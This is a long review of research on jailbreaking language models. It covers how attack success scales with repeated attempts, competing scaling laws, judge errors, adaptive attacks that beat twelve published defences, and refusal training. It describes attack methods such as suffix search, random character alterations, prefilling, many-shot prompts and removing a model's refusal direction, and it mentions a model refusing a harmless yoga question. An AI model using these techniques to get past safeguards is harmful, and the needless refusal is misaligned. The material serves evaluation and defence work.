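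Feng and colleagues chose α = 0.4 and β = 4 for a simulation. With these values, the average p is α/(α + β), or 9%, and C is about 1.69. The approximation gives a success rate of 73% after 100 attempts, 89% after 1,000 and 96% after 10,000. If every request had a p of 9%, 100 attempts would break more than 99.9% of them. With α at 0.4, each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the share of requests not yet broken by a factor of only 2.5.

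SALSA's results on Llama-2-13b-chat fit a much narrower spread of p. With α = 4 and β = 76, the average p is 5%, and the exact equation gives 51% at 15 suffixes, 86% at 50 and 96% at 100, all within three percentage points of the measurements. Other values of α and β would fit about as well, since the test had only 100 requests. Feng and colleagues stress that α and β are specific to the combination of attack, target, judge and request set, so a value fitted to one test is a poor guide to another.

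Their equation also explains the power law that Hughes and colleagues found. When the success rate is close to 100%, −log(ASR@N) is nearly equal to 1 − ASR@N, so the two power laws match, with b equal to α. They differ at lower success rates.

### Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100

The simple formula fails on the requests that matter most if p is estimated from each request's share of successes in 100 attempts. When all 100 attempts on a request fail, its estimated p is zero, so the formula predicts that no further attempt will ever succeed.

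Feng and colleagues instead fit α and β to the success counts of all the requests together, so that the pattern among the breakable requests helps to estimate how hard the rest are. Their preferred forecast, which they call anchored, then starts from the success rate already measured at n attempts and uses only α to extend it to N:

forecast ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

Suppose the measured success rate is 73% at 100 attempts and α is 0.4. The share of requests that fail on every attempt is then forecast to shrink by a factor of 2.5, from 27% at 100 attempts to about 11% at 1,000, which gives a success rate of 89%.

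They tested the method on the 159 HarmBench requests in 12 combinations of three attacks, two targets (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini) and two automated judges. Forecasts of the success rate at 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the request-by-request method. The paper's abstract gives this as an 86.2% reduction in error. Its introduction gives an error of 1.25 points and a reduction of 89.6%, but the 12 errors in the results table average 1.66. The largest error was about six points, when the forecast was 82.5% and the measured rate was 88.6%.

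The same equation can be rearranged to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. In three cases where the attack needed 223, 320 and 484 attempts to reach 95%, the forecasts were 197, 382 and 466. This number may be more useful to a developer, who can compare it directly with the number of attempts an account limit allows.

### Why the best attack at N = 1 can lose at N = 100

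Two of the three attacks were ADV-LLM, a trained suffix generator, and the random alteration of letters and capitals from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. Against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM did better than the random alterations with a single attempt, but they had overtaken it by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, the random alterations succeeded on 93% of requests and ADV-LLM on 75%.

The success rate at N = 1 depends only on the average p, but at large N it depends on how many requests have a p close to zero. Suppose attack A works half the time on 40% of requests and never on the others, while attack B has a 3% chance per attempt on every request. With one attempt, A succeeds on 20% of requests and B on 3%. B catches up after about 17 attempts, and after 100 it has succeeded on 95% of requests while A remains at 40%. A developer who compared the two attacks with one attempt each would prepare for A,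 even though B is the greater threat when attackers can make many attempts.

The ranking of defences can change with the number of attempts for the same reason. A defence that completely blocks most requests but leaves a few unprotected may score worse in a single-attempt test than one that makes every request moderately hard to get through, but protect more requests against an attacker with thousands of attempts.

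The ranking also depends on the target. ADV-LLM was trained to attack Llama-3-8B. Against the closely related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its success rate reached 99% to 100% with 1,000 attempts, higher than that of the random alterations under both judges.

### The dispute over large N

A forecast from 100 attempts to 1,000 spans only a factor of ten, and several different curves would fit the data over that range. Those curves give different predictions for an attacker who makes 10,000 or a million attempts.

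Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a strong attack changes the form of the law. They drew repeated answers from Llama and OLMo chat models, first to plain harmful requests and then to requests with an adversarial string from GCG or from AutoDAN, a program that evolves readable attack prompts. (They call this prompt injection, though the attacker adds the string to their own request.) Without a string, the share of unbroken requests fell as a power of N. With one, it fell faster, and the data fitted a law with an added exponential term:

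1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN).

The extra exponential term depends on an assumption about the safest requests. If p can be arbitrarily close to zero, a few requests will survive any given number of attempts, so μ is zero and only the power law remains. If the attack gives even the safest request some minimum chance of success per attempt, that minimum is 1 − e^(−μ), and no request is likely to survive for long. With a minimum of 1%, the exponential term alone cuts the share of surviving requests more than 20,000-fold over 1,000 attempts. Halder and colleagues found that the curve for a stronger commercial model from OpenAI stayed close to a power law even under attack. They interpret this as a sign that the attack was too weak, relative to the model's safety training, to create a minimum.

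*Escaping Alignment*, a September 2026 paper by the physicist Marco Biroli, disputes both the fixed exponent and the exponential term. Biroli borrows a model from the physics of glass, in which a particle escapes from a trap by crossing a barrier. Each request has a baseline barrier, set by the language model's safety training, and each altered version of the prompt adds a random barrier. The combined barrier is E = −log p, so a p of 1% corresponds to a barrier of 4.6 and a p of 0.01% to one of 9.2. The model has five parameters: the average and spread of the baseline barriers, the average and spread of how susceptible requests are to alteration, and the correlation between baseline barrier and susceptibility.

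Biroli disagrees with Feng and colleagues about how many requests have very high barriers. In Biroli's model the barriers roughly follow a bell curve, which makes very high barriers much rarer than they are under a Beta distribution. If they are that rare, the attacker runs out of nearly unbreakable requests, and the exponent grows slowly, roughly in proportion to log N, instead of staying at α.

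To test this, Biroli attacked five open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using up to 400 AdvBench requests. Most runs added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, and a smaller set altered characters as Hughes and colleagues had. In a run of 10,000 attempts per request on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the exponent rose from 0.1 at N = 2 to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of levelling off. Biroli then fitted each law to the first 100 variants of each prompt on two Qwen2.5 models and extrapolated it to 10,000. The barrier model's estimate of the share of survivors was typically wrong by a factor of 1.2, and the Beta law's by a factor of 1.7 on one model and nearly 2 on the other. A plain power law did worse, and was wrong by a factor of about 20 under one set of labels.

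Older results are also consistent with an exponent that rises with N. Of the 12 forecasts by Feng and colleagues, nine were too low and two were too high, and the power law of Hughes and colleagues underestimated success on the models that broke most often. A power law with a fixed exponent would make errors like these if the real exponent rose with N, but also if the curve had started to turn exponential. The errors are therefore evidence against a fixed exponent, but they don't show what should replace it.

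Biroli explains the exponential term as a side effect of small test sets. A test with 400 requests has one hardest request, for which each attempt has a fixed probability p above zero of succeeding. Once the attacker has made enough attempts to break nearly all the others, the measured curve depends mainly on that request, and the chance that N attempts at it all fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially. When Biroli recalculated the results for random subsets of the requests, the curve became exponential after fewer attempts in smaller subsets, as this explanation predicts.

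This does not show that Halder and colleagues are wrong, because Biroli tested random alterations, and the paper says that its model does not cover search methods like GCG. Halder and colleagues saw the exponential term only when they added the attack string, as their explanation predicts. But a finite test set would also produce this pattern, because a strong string raises p for every request, including the hardest, so the attack succeeds on every request in the set after fewer attempts.

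The table gives the share of requests still unbroken under each of the three laws, and shows how far apart the laws can be after 1,000 attempts even when they agree up to that point. The growing-exponent law uses Biroli's fitted values for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the other two are adjusted to match it at 100 and 1,000 attempts. The 0.1% floor is made up for the example.

| Law | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
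|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed exponent (Feng and colleagues) | 37% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Growing exponent (Biroli) | 37% | 7% | 0.4% |
| Power law with a floor of 0.1% on p (Halder and colleagues) | 37% | 7% | 0.0004% |

In a test with 400 requests, the fixed-exponent law predicts about five survivors after 10,000 attempts, the growing-exponent law predicts about two, and the floor law predicts none. Differences that small could be due to chance. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) gives 100 to 500 requests as the usual size of such test sets, so most existing data can't distinguish between the laws at around 10,000 attempts. With 4,000 requests, the predictions would be about 54, 17 and none.

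A larger set would also directly test Biroli's explanation of the exponential term. If Halder and colleagues are right about the floor, the curve should turn exponential at about the same N however many requests the test includes. If the effect comes from the size of the set, the turn should move to larger N as researchers add requests. The experiment would need GCG or AutoDAN strings, because the exponential term appeared with those, and a strict judge. A judge that mistakes 1% of harmless answers for jailbreaks creates a false floor of 1% on the success rate for every request, even those the model always refuses. In Biroli's data for the 3B model, every request was broken within about 100 attempts according to a lenient judge, but some remained unbroken after 10,000 according to a strict one.

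For the weak models in these experiments, the choice of law matters little in practice because all three predict that an attacker with 10,000 attempts will succeed on nearly every request. It matters more for a well-defended model, where only a few requests succeed within the first hundred attempts. A developer who fitted a fixed exponent to those attempts and extrapolated to a million could badly underestimate the attacker's success rate if the exponent grows. None of the three groups has measured a current frontier model over that range.

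In Biroli's model, for a given average barrier, a wider spread of barriers across requests makes a language model weaker against a few attempts but stronger against very many, because more requests are easy and some are extremely hard. Biroli's model treats all requests as equally harmful, but a developer would want the highest barriers on the requests that could do the most damage. An overall success rate does not show which requests have the highest barriers.

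### New variants and repeated answers

An attacker with 1,000 attempts can send 1,000 different versions of a prompt once each, or ten versions a hundred times each. Researchers often call both N = 1,000. Feng and colleagues count complete attempts, each with a new prompt, answer and verdict. Halder and colleagues count answers sampled from the same prompt. Some of the disagreement about the law may therefore come from measuring different things.

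Biroli separated the effect of trying more variants of a prompt from the effect of drawing more answers to each variant, using 100 variants of each prompt and 300 answers per variant. While the number of answers per variant is small, only the total number of answers matters, so ten answers to one variant help the attacker about as much as one answer to each of ten variants. Beyond a certain point, which the fitted values place between about 2 and 15 answers per variant depending on the model, more answers to the same variant help less and less. Some variants work fairly often, and a few answers are enough to find that out, while others almost never work however often the attacker resends them.

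Hughes and colleagues had seen signs of this in 2024. When they sent successful text prompts again, the prompts worked only about 30% of the time. When they reduced the randomness of the answers, individual prompts tended either to keep working or to keep failing. So a test that repeats one prompt 1,000 times can make a model look much safer than a test with 1,000 variants would, and a reported N means little unless the researchers say which they did.

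### What the number of attempts leaves out

Two attackers with the same number of attempts can have very different chances of success if one is more capable than the other. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) measured this effect by having language models imitate human testers who try to talk a target model into a forbidden answer. It compared more than 500 pairings of attacker and target, with up to 25 attempts per request. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The success rate followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the capability gap, although some pairings fell far from the curve.

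An S-shaped curve means that extra ability makes little difference when one side is far ahead and a large difference when the two are evenly matched. A safety test can therefore go out of date even if the target model doesn't change, because a model that resisted 25 attempts by the best attacker available at its release may fail within 25 attempts by a newer one. This result may not apply to random alterations and gibberish suffixes, which don't depend on persuasion.

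A better method can also reduce the number of attempts an attacker needs. Hughes and colleagues combined their random alterations with many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. The examples alone succeeded on 6.3% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding them to the alterations cut the number of attempts needed for a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274. A limit of 1,000 attempts per request would have kept the alterations alone below that rate, but not the combined attack.

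The amount of computation per attempt varies just as widely. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) measures attacks by the total number of arithmetic operations, which it estimates as twice the number of tokens processed times the number of parameters in the model. An attempt that uses 1,000 tokens and an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 trillion operations. The total includes operations by the target model, the judge and any model that writes the prompts. The paper points out that looking up a ready-made jailbreak in a list counts as no computation, even if finding that jailbreak took months of computing.

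Comparing attacks by time instead of by number of attempts can change which one looks better. In tests by Beetham and colleagues, a single suffix from GCG succeeded on 86% of requests, and a single suffix from GPT-2 succeeded on 33%. But GCG took about 15 minutes to find its suffix, and GPT-2 could write more than 10,000 in that time. With 100 suffixes, which took about eight seconds to write, GPT-2 succeeded on 79% of requests. This comparison favours GPT-2 because it leaves out the time the target model takes to answer. Total computing time will matter most to someone attacking a private copy of an open-weight model, while someone with a rate-limited account on a commercial service will care about the number of attempts and may be willing to spend 15 minutes of their own computing time improving each one.

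Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, compared four kinds of attack by the amount of computing they use. The attacks were optimising a string, as GCG does, having a language model refine its own prompts, sampling many prompts and selecting among them, and evolving prompts with a genetic algorithm. Methods that rewrite prompts achieved more success with the same amount of computing than those that optimise strings. Wang and colleagues describe the success of all four with a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly at first and then levels off. This curve can level off below 100%, whereas under the laws of Feng, Halder and Biroli, success always approaches 100% if the attacker keeps going. If a test stops soon after the curve flattens, its results can't show whether success has reached a ceiling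 or is still rising slowly as the attacker gets through the hardest requests.

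## How to measure robustness to many attempts

Every curve of attack success rate against the number of attempts, N, depends on a judge's verdicts and on the assumption that the N attempts are really different. An error in either can change the reported success rate by tens of percentage points.

### Judge errors at large N

False successes accumulate with N just as real ones do. If a judge mistakes one harmless answer in 1,000 for a jailbreak, and its mistakes are independent, it will report a false success for about 63% of requests at N = 1,000, even if the model never gives a forbidden answer. Keeping false successes to 1% of requests would require a judge that makes at most one such mistake in 100,000 answers.

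Judge errors distort the results most for the safest models, because attacks on them rarely succeed. If a model gives a forbidden answer once in 10,000 attempts, a judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers will report about ten false jailbreaks along with the real one.

Kumar and colleagues measured the effect for AmpleGCG, the suffix generator trained on GCG's output. With 200 suffixes per request, one judge counted a success for 99% of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, but two judges agreed on a success for only 90%. With 400 suffixes, the figures were 99% and 93%. The gap probably narrowed because Llama 2 is easy to break, so more attempts produced an answer that both judges counted as a success. On a model that attacks almost never break, more attempts would mostly add false successes, and the gap should widen.

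Human labels suggest that automated judges make many such mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers from four open-weight models. An automated judge had called all of these answers harmful. The paper reports that 1,437 of them were harmful and that this was 78% of the total, but it is 22%. The count is more likely to be right than the percentage, because the paper also reports fewer answers at each higher harmfulness score. If so, the judge was wrong about nearly four in five of the answers.

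The team then gave four other judges a balanced set of harmful and harmless answers from this collection, and on average they did only slightly better than chance. Judges would do better on ordinary test results, because the collection leaves out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. But the confusing answers matter most when an attacker makes many attempts. A Best-of-N attack in these tests made up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gave it many chances to produce an answer the judge would misread.

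Schwinn and colleagues suggest multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that are correct. This is only a rough correction when N is large. If precision is 50%, a request with one positive verdict has a 50% chance of being a real success. A request with five positive verdicts has a 97% chance that at least one is correct, if the judge's errors are independent. They may not be, because a judge that makes an error on a request once may well do so again.

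It is safer to have people check the positive verdicts, as Hughes and colleagues did for Best-of-N. A test with 100 requests and 1,000 attempts at each produces 100,000 answers, but a judge with an error rate of one in 1,000 would add only about 100 false successes for people to discard. Checking positive verdicts does not reveal jailbreaks that the judge missed, so people also need to read a random sample of the other answers.

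### Attempts that are really different

Even with a perfect judge, ASR@N is misleading if the attempts are copies of one another. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this flaw in their own experiment in *Depth, Not Breadth*. They had made 100 attempts at each of 100 requests with two attacks. One attack changed the letters at random each time. The other disguised the request as a code-completion task and used the same prompt every time. They had set the target model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero, so the 100 code-prompt attempts at each request were one attempt repeated, apart from small accidental variations in the computer's processing. Each stored answer was genuine, so nothing looked wrong. The team raised the temperature and ran all the tests again.

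As a check, they recommend counting the distinct answers to each request, dividing by N and taking the median across requests. In the main corrected tests, the median share was between 0.97 and 1.00. A low share does not always mean a flawed test, because a filter may return the same notice each time it blocks a request.

A high share of distinct answers does not prove that the attempts were independent, either, because small differences in wording can raise the share even when the extra attempts gain the attacker little. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at temperature zero. The answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% of the time for Sonnet 4.6.

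Zhang and colleagues also show why a test should report the share of requests broken as well as the share of attempts that succeed. On Gemma-2-9B, they compared a separate safety classifier with SAGE, a defence that tells the target model to assess each request before answering it. Only 0.2% of individual attempts succeeded against SAGE, compared with 4.4% against the classifier, so by that measure SAGE was about 20 times safer. But SAGE's few failures were spread across many different requests, and after 100 attempts per request the attacker had broken 12 of the 100 requests under SAGE and 10 under the classifier.

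### Prompts that work only some of the time

Monteuuis and colleagues describe a jailbreak prompt that worked on only five of ten tries against its target, although the method that produced it had a published success rate of 80%. They ran four attacks on five open-weight models and counted a success only if ten verdicts in a row were positive. Success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points lower than those based on a single verdict.

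The fall disappeared when the team set the judge's temperature to zero, so it came from the judge giving inconsistent verdicts on borderline answers, not from unreliable jailbreaks. The effect was largest for Crescendo, an attack that builds up to a harmful request over several turns. With ten verdicts required, Crescendo scored 86% with the judge at temperature zero and 32% at temperature one. Some of these comparisons used only ten prompts, so the figures are rough. Setting the temperature to zero also makes the judge's verdicts consistent but not necessarily correct.

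An attacker who can resend a prompt doesn't need it to work every time. If it works half the time, five tries give a 97% chance of at least one success. Repeatability matters more to someone who wants to use one universal jailbreak at every step of a long project. But requiring ten successes in a row to count a prompt as successful would greatly understate the danger from either attacker, because a prompt that works 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of passing. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting ASR@N first and then, separately, how often the successful prompts work again.

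### Whether the answers are useful

Two attacks with the same success rate can produce answers of different quality. With 100 suffixes per request, SALSA and AmpleGCG-Plus both succeeded on every request to Mistral-7B, an older open-weight model. Rajput and Subramanyam asked four researchers to rate answers to 20 of the requests. For each request, the researchers rated one answer from each attack, and the automated judge had already marked both answers as successful.

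| Average rating (1 to 5) | AmpleGCG-Plus | SALSA |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the request | 3.62 | 4.62 |
| Harmfulness | 3.79 | 4.26 |
| Fluency | 3.65 | 4.26 |

In Rajput and Subramanyam's figures, the attacks differed more in relevance than in harmfulness, although they say the attacks differed most in harmfulness. Some of AmpleGCG-Plus's successes apparently did not give the attacker what they asked for. The sample is small, and average ratings don't show how many answers were useless.

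Zhang and colleagues set a stricter standard than SAGE, counting an attack as successful only if the answer included specific details that someone could act on. Under SAGE, their code-completion attack succeeded on 67 of 100 requests on Llama-3.1-8B, 22 on Qwen2.5-7B and 15 on Gemma-2-9B. Under the stricter standard, it succeeded on 24, 8 and 1.

Small models may give vague answers because they know little. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether jailbreaks make stronger models less capable, an effect known as the jailbreak tax. The Anthropic team collected 28 jailbreaks from the company's bug bounty programme, the UK and US government AI safety institutes and published research. Nineteen used ciphers to hide the request and the answer. The team used the jailbreaks on five Claude models as they took five multiple-choice tests,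 mostly in biology. For each jailbreak and test, it tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best score.

Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Opus 4.6, thinking at maximum effort, lost only 7.7%. Weaker models lost more partly because they could not decode the harder ciphers. GCG suffixes barely lowered any model's score. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that searches for a prefix that gets past a safety classifier, lowered Opus 4.6's score by about 2%. This makes sense because a gibberish suffix or prefix leaves the request in plain words, so the model has nothing to decode.

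The jailbreak tax was higher on harder tasks. Across all the models, it averaged 12.0% on a biology test that relied mainly on recall and 21.8% on one that needed more reasoning. Guiding someone through a long project is harder than answering multiple-choice questions, and in a preliminary experiment with a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful, some of the jailbreaks cut performance on a task with many steps by an average of 40%. Zhu and colleagues still advise developers not to rely on the jailbreak tax for safety. Their results support that advice most strongly for attacks that leave the request readable, such as suffixes.

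### Fixed attack sets and adaptive attacks

Many attempts cannot make up for a weak attack. The red team at AI4I, an Italian institute, made about 50,000 attempts on each of Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with fixed techniques such as ciphers and role-plays, and at most 0.2% succeeded (AI4I, 2026). Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from adaptive attacks, in which another language model rewrote the prompt after each refusal, and most of these jailbreaks needed only one or two rewrites. The team counted a success only when at least four of five judge models agreed, so errors by a single judge are unlikely to explain the difference.

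*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences with adaptive attacks, chosen and tuned for each one. These attacks succeeded far more often than those in the defences' original evaluations, most of which reported success rates near zero (2% for MetaSecAlign, for example). They also succeeded far more often than a benchmark's fixed attacks, which worked as little as 1% of the time when Nasr and colleagues ran them against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching.

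| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks trusted text, or repeats the user's task | above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a safety prompt tuned against known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
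| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filters text with a separate classifier | above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | every case |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

Only RPO and Circuit Breakers are mainly defences against jailbreaks. The other ten address prompt injection, so the results are weaker evidence about jailbreaks than the number of defences suggests. Still, Kumar and colleagues had also tested Circuit Breakers, using AmpleGCG-Plus with 200 suffixes per request, and succeeded on only 10 of 520 requests. The adaptive attack by Nasr and colleagues succeeded on every request. The two teams used different sets of requests, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A developer who tested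 only with AmpleGCG-Plus would have greatly overestimated the defence's robustness.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks ample computing power and useful feedback, such as the classifier's confidence score in attacks on the filters. They tested whether an attacker could break each defence at all, and did not measure how success grew with the number of attempts. A defence that fails this test could still slow down an attacker who has few attempts and sees only that the system blocked the request.

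They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of cases, the participants collectively succeeded on every case, while an automated search succeeded on 69%. The search therefore missed real weaknesses, but this doesn't show that one person is better than the search, because hundreds of people together can try many more ideas than one.

### What system cards report

Reporting attack success rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts would let readers compare models at the same sampling budget. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 comes close to this for prompt injection. According to VentureBeat, it breaks down the results by number of attempts, type of system and safeguards. The success rate on the computer-use system climbed steeply with more attempts, but in a coding environment it was still 0% after 200. That is a strong result, but if each attempt had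 a 1.5% chance of success, all 200 attempts on a single case would fail about 5% of the time.

Headline results from later in 2026 are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers prompt injection separately for coding, computer use and browser use. Its summary describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external prompt injection benchmark. This ranks the models but does not show how quickly repeated attempts succeed.

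OpenAI plots success against the number of attempts in its multi-turn jailbreak test, but some of its headline figures are averages. In August 2026, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded. Indirect attacks hide instructions in material such as emails and web pages. OpenAI also says its newer model, Astra, refuses 91.5% of requests in cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

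An average like this sets only loose limits on ASR@N. If the average is p and attempts on each case are independent, ASR@N lies between p and 1 − (1 − p)^N. It equals p if attempts always succeed on some cases and never on the rest, and it reaches the upper limit if every case is equally hard.

| Average for one attempt | Possible range at N = 10 | Possible range at N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (direct attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.05% to 0.5% | 0.05% to 4.9% |
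| 3.77% (indirect attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol) | 3.8% to 32% | 3.8% to 98% |
| 8.5% (not refused, Astra) | 8.5% to 59% | 8.5% to over 99.9% |

The last row counts every answer that isn't a refusal as a success, which overstates the danger, and it covers only the model's own refusals. But unless the average success rate is extremely low, even a precise estimate of it barely narrows the range of possible success rates at 100 attempts.

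### Discounting success by the number of attempts

ASR@N gives an attack the same credit for succeeding on the first attempt as on the hundredth. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, argue that a slower success should count for less, because each extra call to the target model gives the provider another chance to notice the attack. They give a failure a score of 0 and a success a score of

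1 − c(K/N)²,

where K is the number of steps after the first, N is the maximum number of steps and c controls the size of the discount.

Menon and Cheng set c to 0.2, so a success scores at least 0.8 however many attempts it took. For PAIR, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt, this scoring lowered the success rate from 60% to 48% on one model, from 31% to 24.8% on another and from 17% to 13.6% on a third. Each new figure is exactly 0.8 times the old one, because Menon and Cheng counted every PAIR attack as using its full budget of 20 steps. We therefore learn nothing new about PAIR from the size of the drop, which follows from their choice of c.

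The score is also a poor way to compare attacks, because N depends on the attack. GCG had a budget of 250 steps, so a GCG success after 20 steps would score 0.999, while a PAIR success after 20 steps scores 0.8. Yet a single GCG step can involve many calls to the model, 512 in the original method according to Nasr and colleagues. Attackers normally run GCG on a private copy of a model, where no provider can notice the calls.

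The number of attempts needed for a first success is easier to interpret than a discounted percentage. If k of M stored attempts at a request succeeded, the expected position of the first success in a random order is (M + 1)/(k + 1). Zhang and colleagues used this measure on models without added defences. On Qwen2.5-7B, their code-completion attack succeeded on 96% of requests within 100 attempts, and random changes to letters succeeded on 92%. But across their three main models, the median number of attempts needed was under 2 for the code-completion attack and between 11 and 25 for the random changes. A strict limit on attempts would hinder the random changes much more. The median leaves out requests on which the attack never succeeded, so it is useful only alongside ASR@N.

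### What a sound test reports

A sound test report gives the attack budget in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test: the number of requests, prompt variants per request and answers per variant. For an adaptive attack, the budget also includes the calls the attacker used to develop the prompt.

Researchers should estimate the judge's error rate by having people check answers produced by the same attack on the same model, because a judge that does well on ordinary answers may do badly on the strange ones that attacks produce. They need about 3,000 harmless answers, all judged correctly, to show with 95% confidence that the judge wrongly reports success on fewer than 1 in 1,000 such answers. Monteuuis and colleagues would also require researchers to report the judge's temperature and how many positive verdicts it takes to count an attack as a success.

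Researchers can draw the curve over N without running a new test at each point. If k of M independent attempts at a request succeeded, the chance that a random selection of N of them includes at least one success is

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two successes in 100 attempts, for example, the chance at N = 10 is 19%. Averaging over all requests gives ASR@N for any N up to M. This does not work for adaptive attacks, because each attempt depends on the ones before it, so researchers have to repeat the whole search several times and record when each run first succeeds.

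The curve applies only to attackers who get the same feedback as the one tested, so evaluators need to report whether that attacker saw full answers, scores or only a notice that the system had blocked the request. They should also report what the attacker knew about the defence. Against MELON, that knowledge alone raised the attack success rate from 76% to 95%.

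## Training models to refuse

When someone runs an open-weight model without filters, the model's trained refusal is the only defence left. Developers mostly strengthen it through more training. Xu and colleagues explain that this approach is appealing because, once the model has learned to resist attacks, each answer takes almost no extra computation. But developers have to repeat the training for every new model.

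### Where the training data stop

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, and at that stage it is not yet trained to refuse. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two versions of Llama-2-7B. The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, while the safety-trained chat version gave none.

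Safety training usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers, including refusals of harmful requests. In preference training, people or other models rate answers, and the model learns to give highly rated answers more often and poorly rated ones less often.

Nearly all of the material used to train models to refuse is ordinary language. Kumar and colleagues point out that developers collect a wide range of undesirable answers but pay little attention to gibberish in the prompt. Developers could not list enough examples to cover it. Llama 2, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10^90 different suffixes of 20 tokens. The model's response to most of these suffixes depends on how well its refusal training carries over from ordinary text.

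### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to the 330 instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues tested how much such openings matter by supplying them to the version without safety training. When its answers had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share that were harmful fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The model had already learned from ordinary text that an opening apology is rarely followed by the thing refused.

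Qi and colleagues also tested the reverse by giving the chat version the start of a harmful answer to continue, a technique called prefilling. The model continued harmfully in 42% of cases when given five tokens and in 57% when given 40.

The probability of a harmful answer h, made up of tokens h₁, h₂ and so on, is a product:

P(h | q) = P(h₁ | q) × P(h₂, h₃, … | q, h₁).

Training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by lowering only the probability that the model starts one, without lowering the probability that it continues once it has started. Both stages of training encourage this. The example answers that people write don't start with bomb-making instructions and then refuse halfway through. And once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening for raters to mark down. This is why GCG, the original suffix search, can succeed by looking only for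 a suffix that makes the model open agreeably. Repeated sampling works for the same reason, since each new answer has a small chance of starting differently.

Qi and colleagues tried to fix this by training on 256 examples in which the answer starts harmfully and then breaks off into a refusal. This reduced the success rate of prefilling 40 tokens from 57% to 4.5%, and that of GCG on AdvBench requests from 65.6% to 19.0%. The general quality of the answers dropped only slightly.

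Suppose, as a made-up example, that each suffix in a bulk attack has a 2% chance of producing a harmful opening, and that the model then continues as often as it did in the prefilling test. Then p is about 1.1% before the extra training and 0.09% after it. The training cuts the attacker's chance of success with 100 attempts from 68% to 9%, but with 1,000 attempts the chance is still 59%.

Later work has extended refusal further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) introduces training examples in stages and measures how strongly the model suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average suppression score was 9.0 with this method and 3.3 with a standard form of preference training.

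Models also seem to detect harm without acting on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal values distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answer gets longer. The signal is clear only at the special tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn, so the method inserts those tokens partway through an answer and reads the signal there.

### How a suffix switches refusal off

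Each layer of a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged the activations separately for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of possible activations. They computed a direction at many places in each model and kept the one that controlled refusal best.

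Arditi and colleagues identified a single direction in the internal activations of each of 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction made each model answer harmful requests, and adding it made each model refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the poses might be dangerous. Anyone who has the weights can make the removal permanent, for less than $5 of computing in the case of a 70-billion-parameter model. Arditi and colleagues caution that the direction may represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal itself, and that larger commercial models may work differently.

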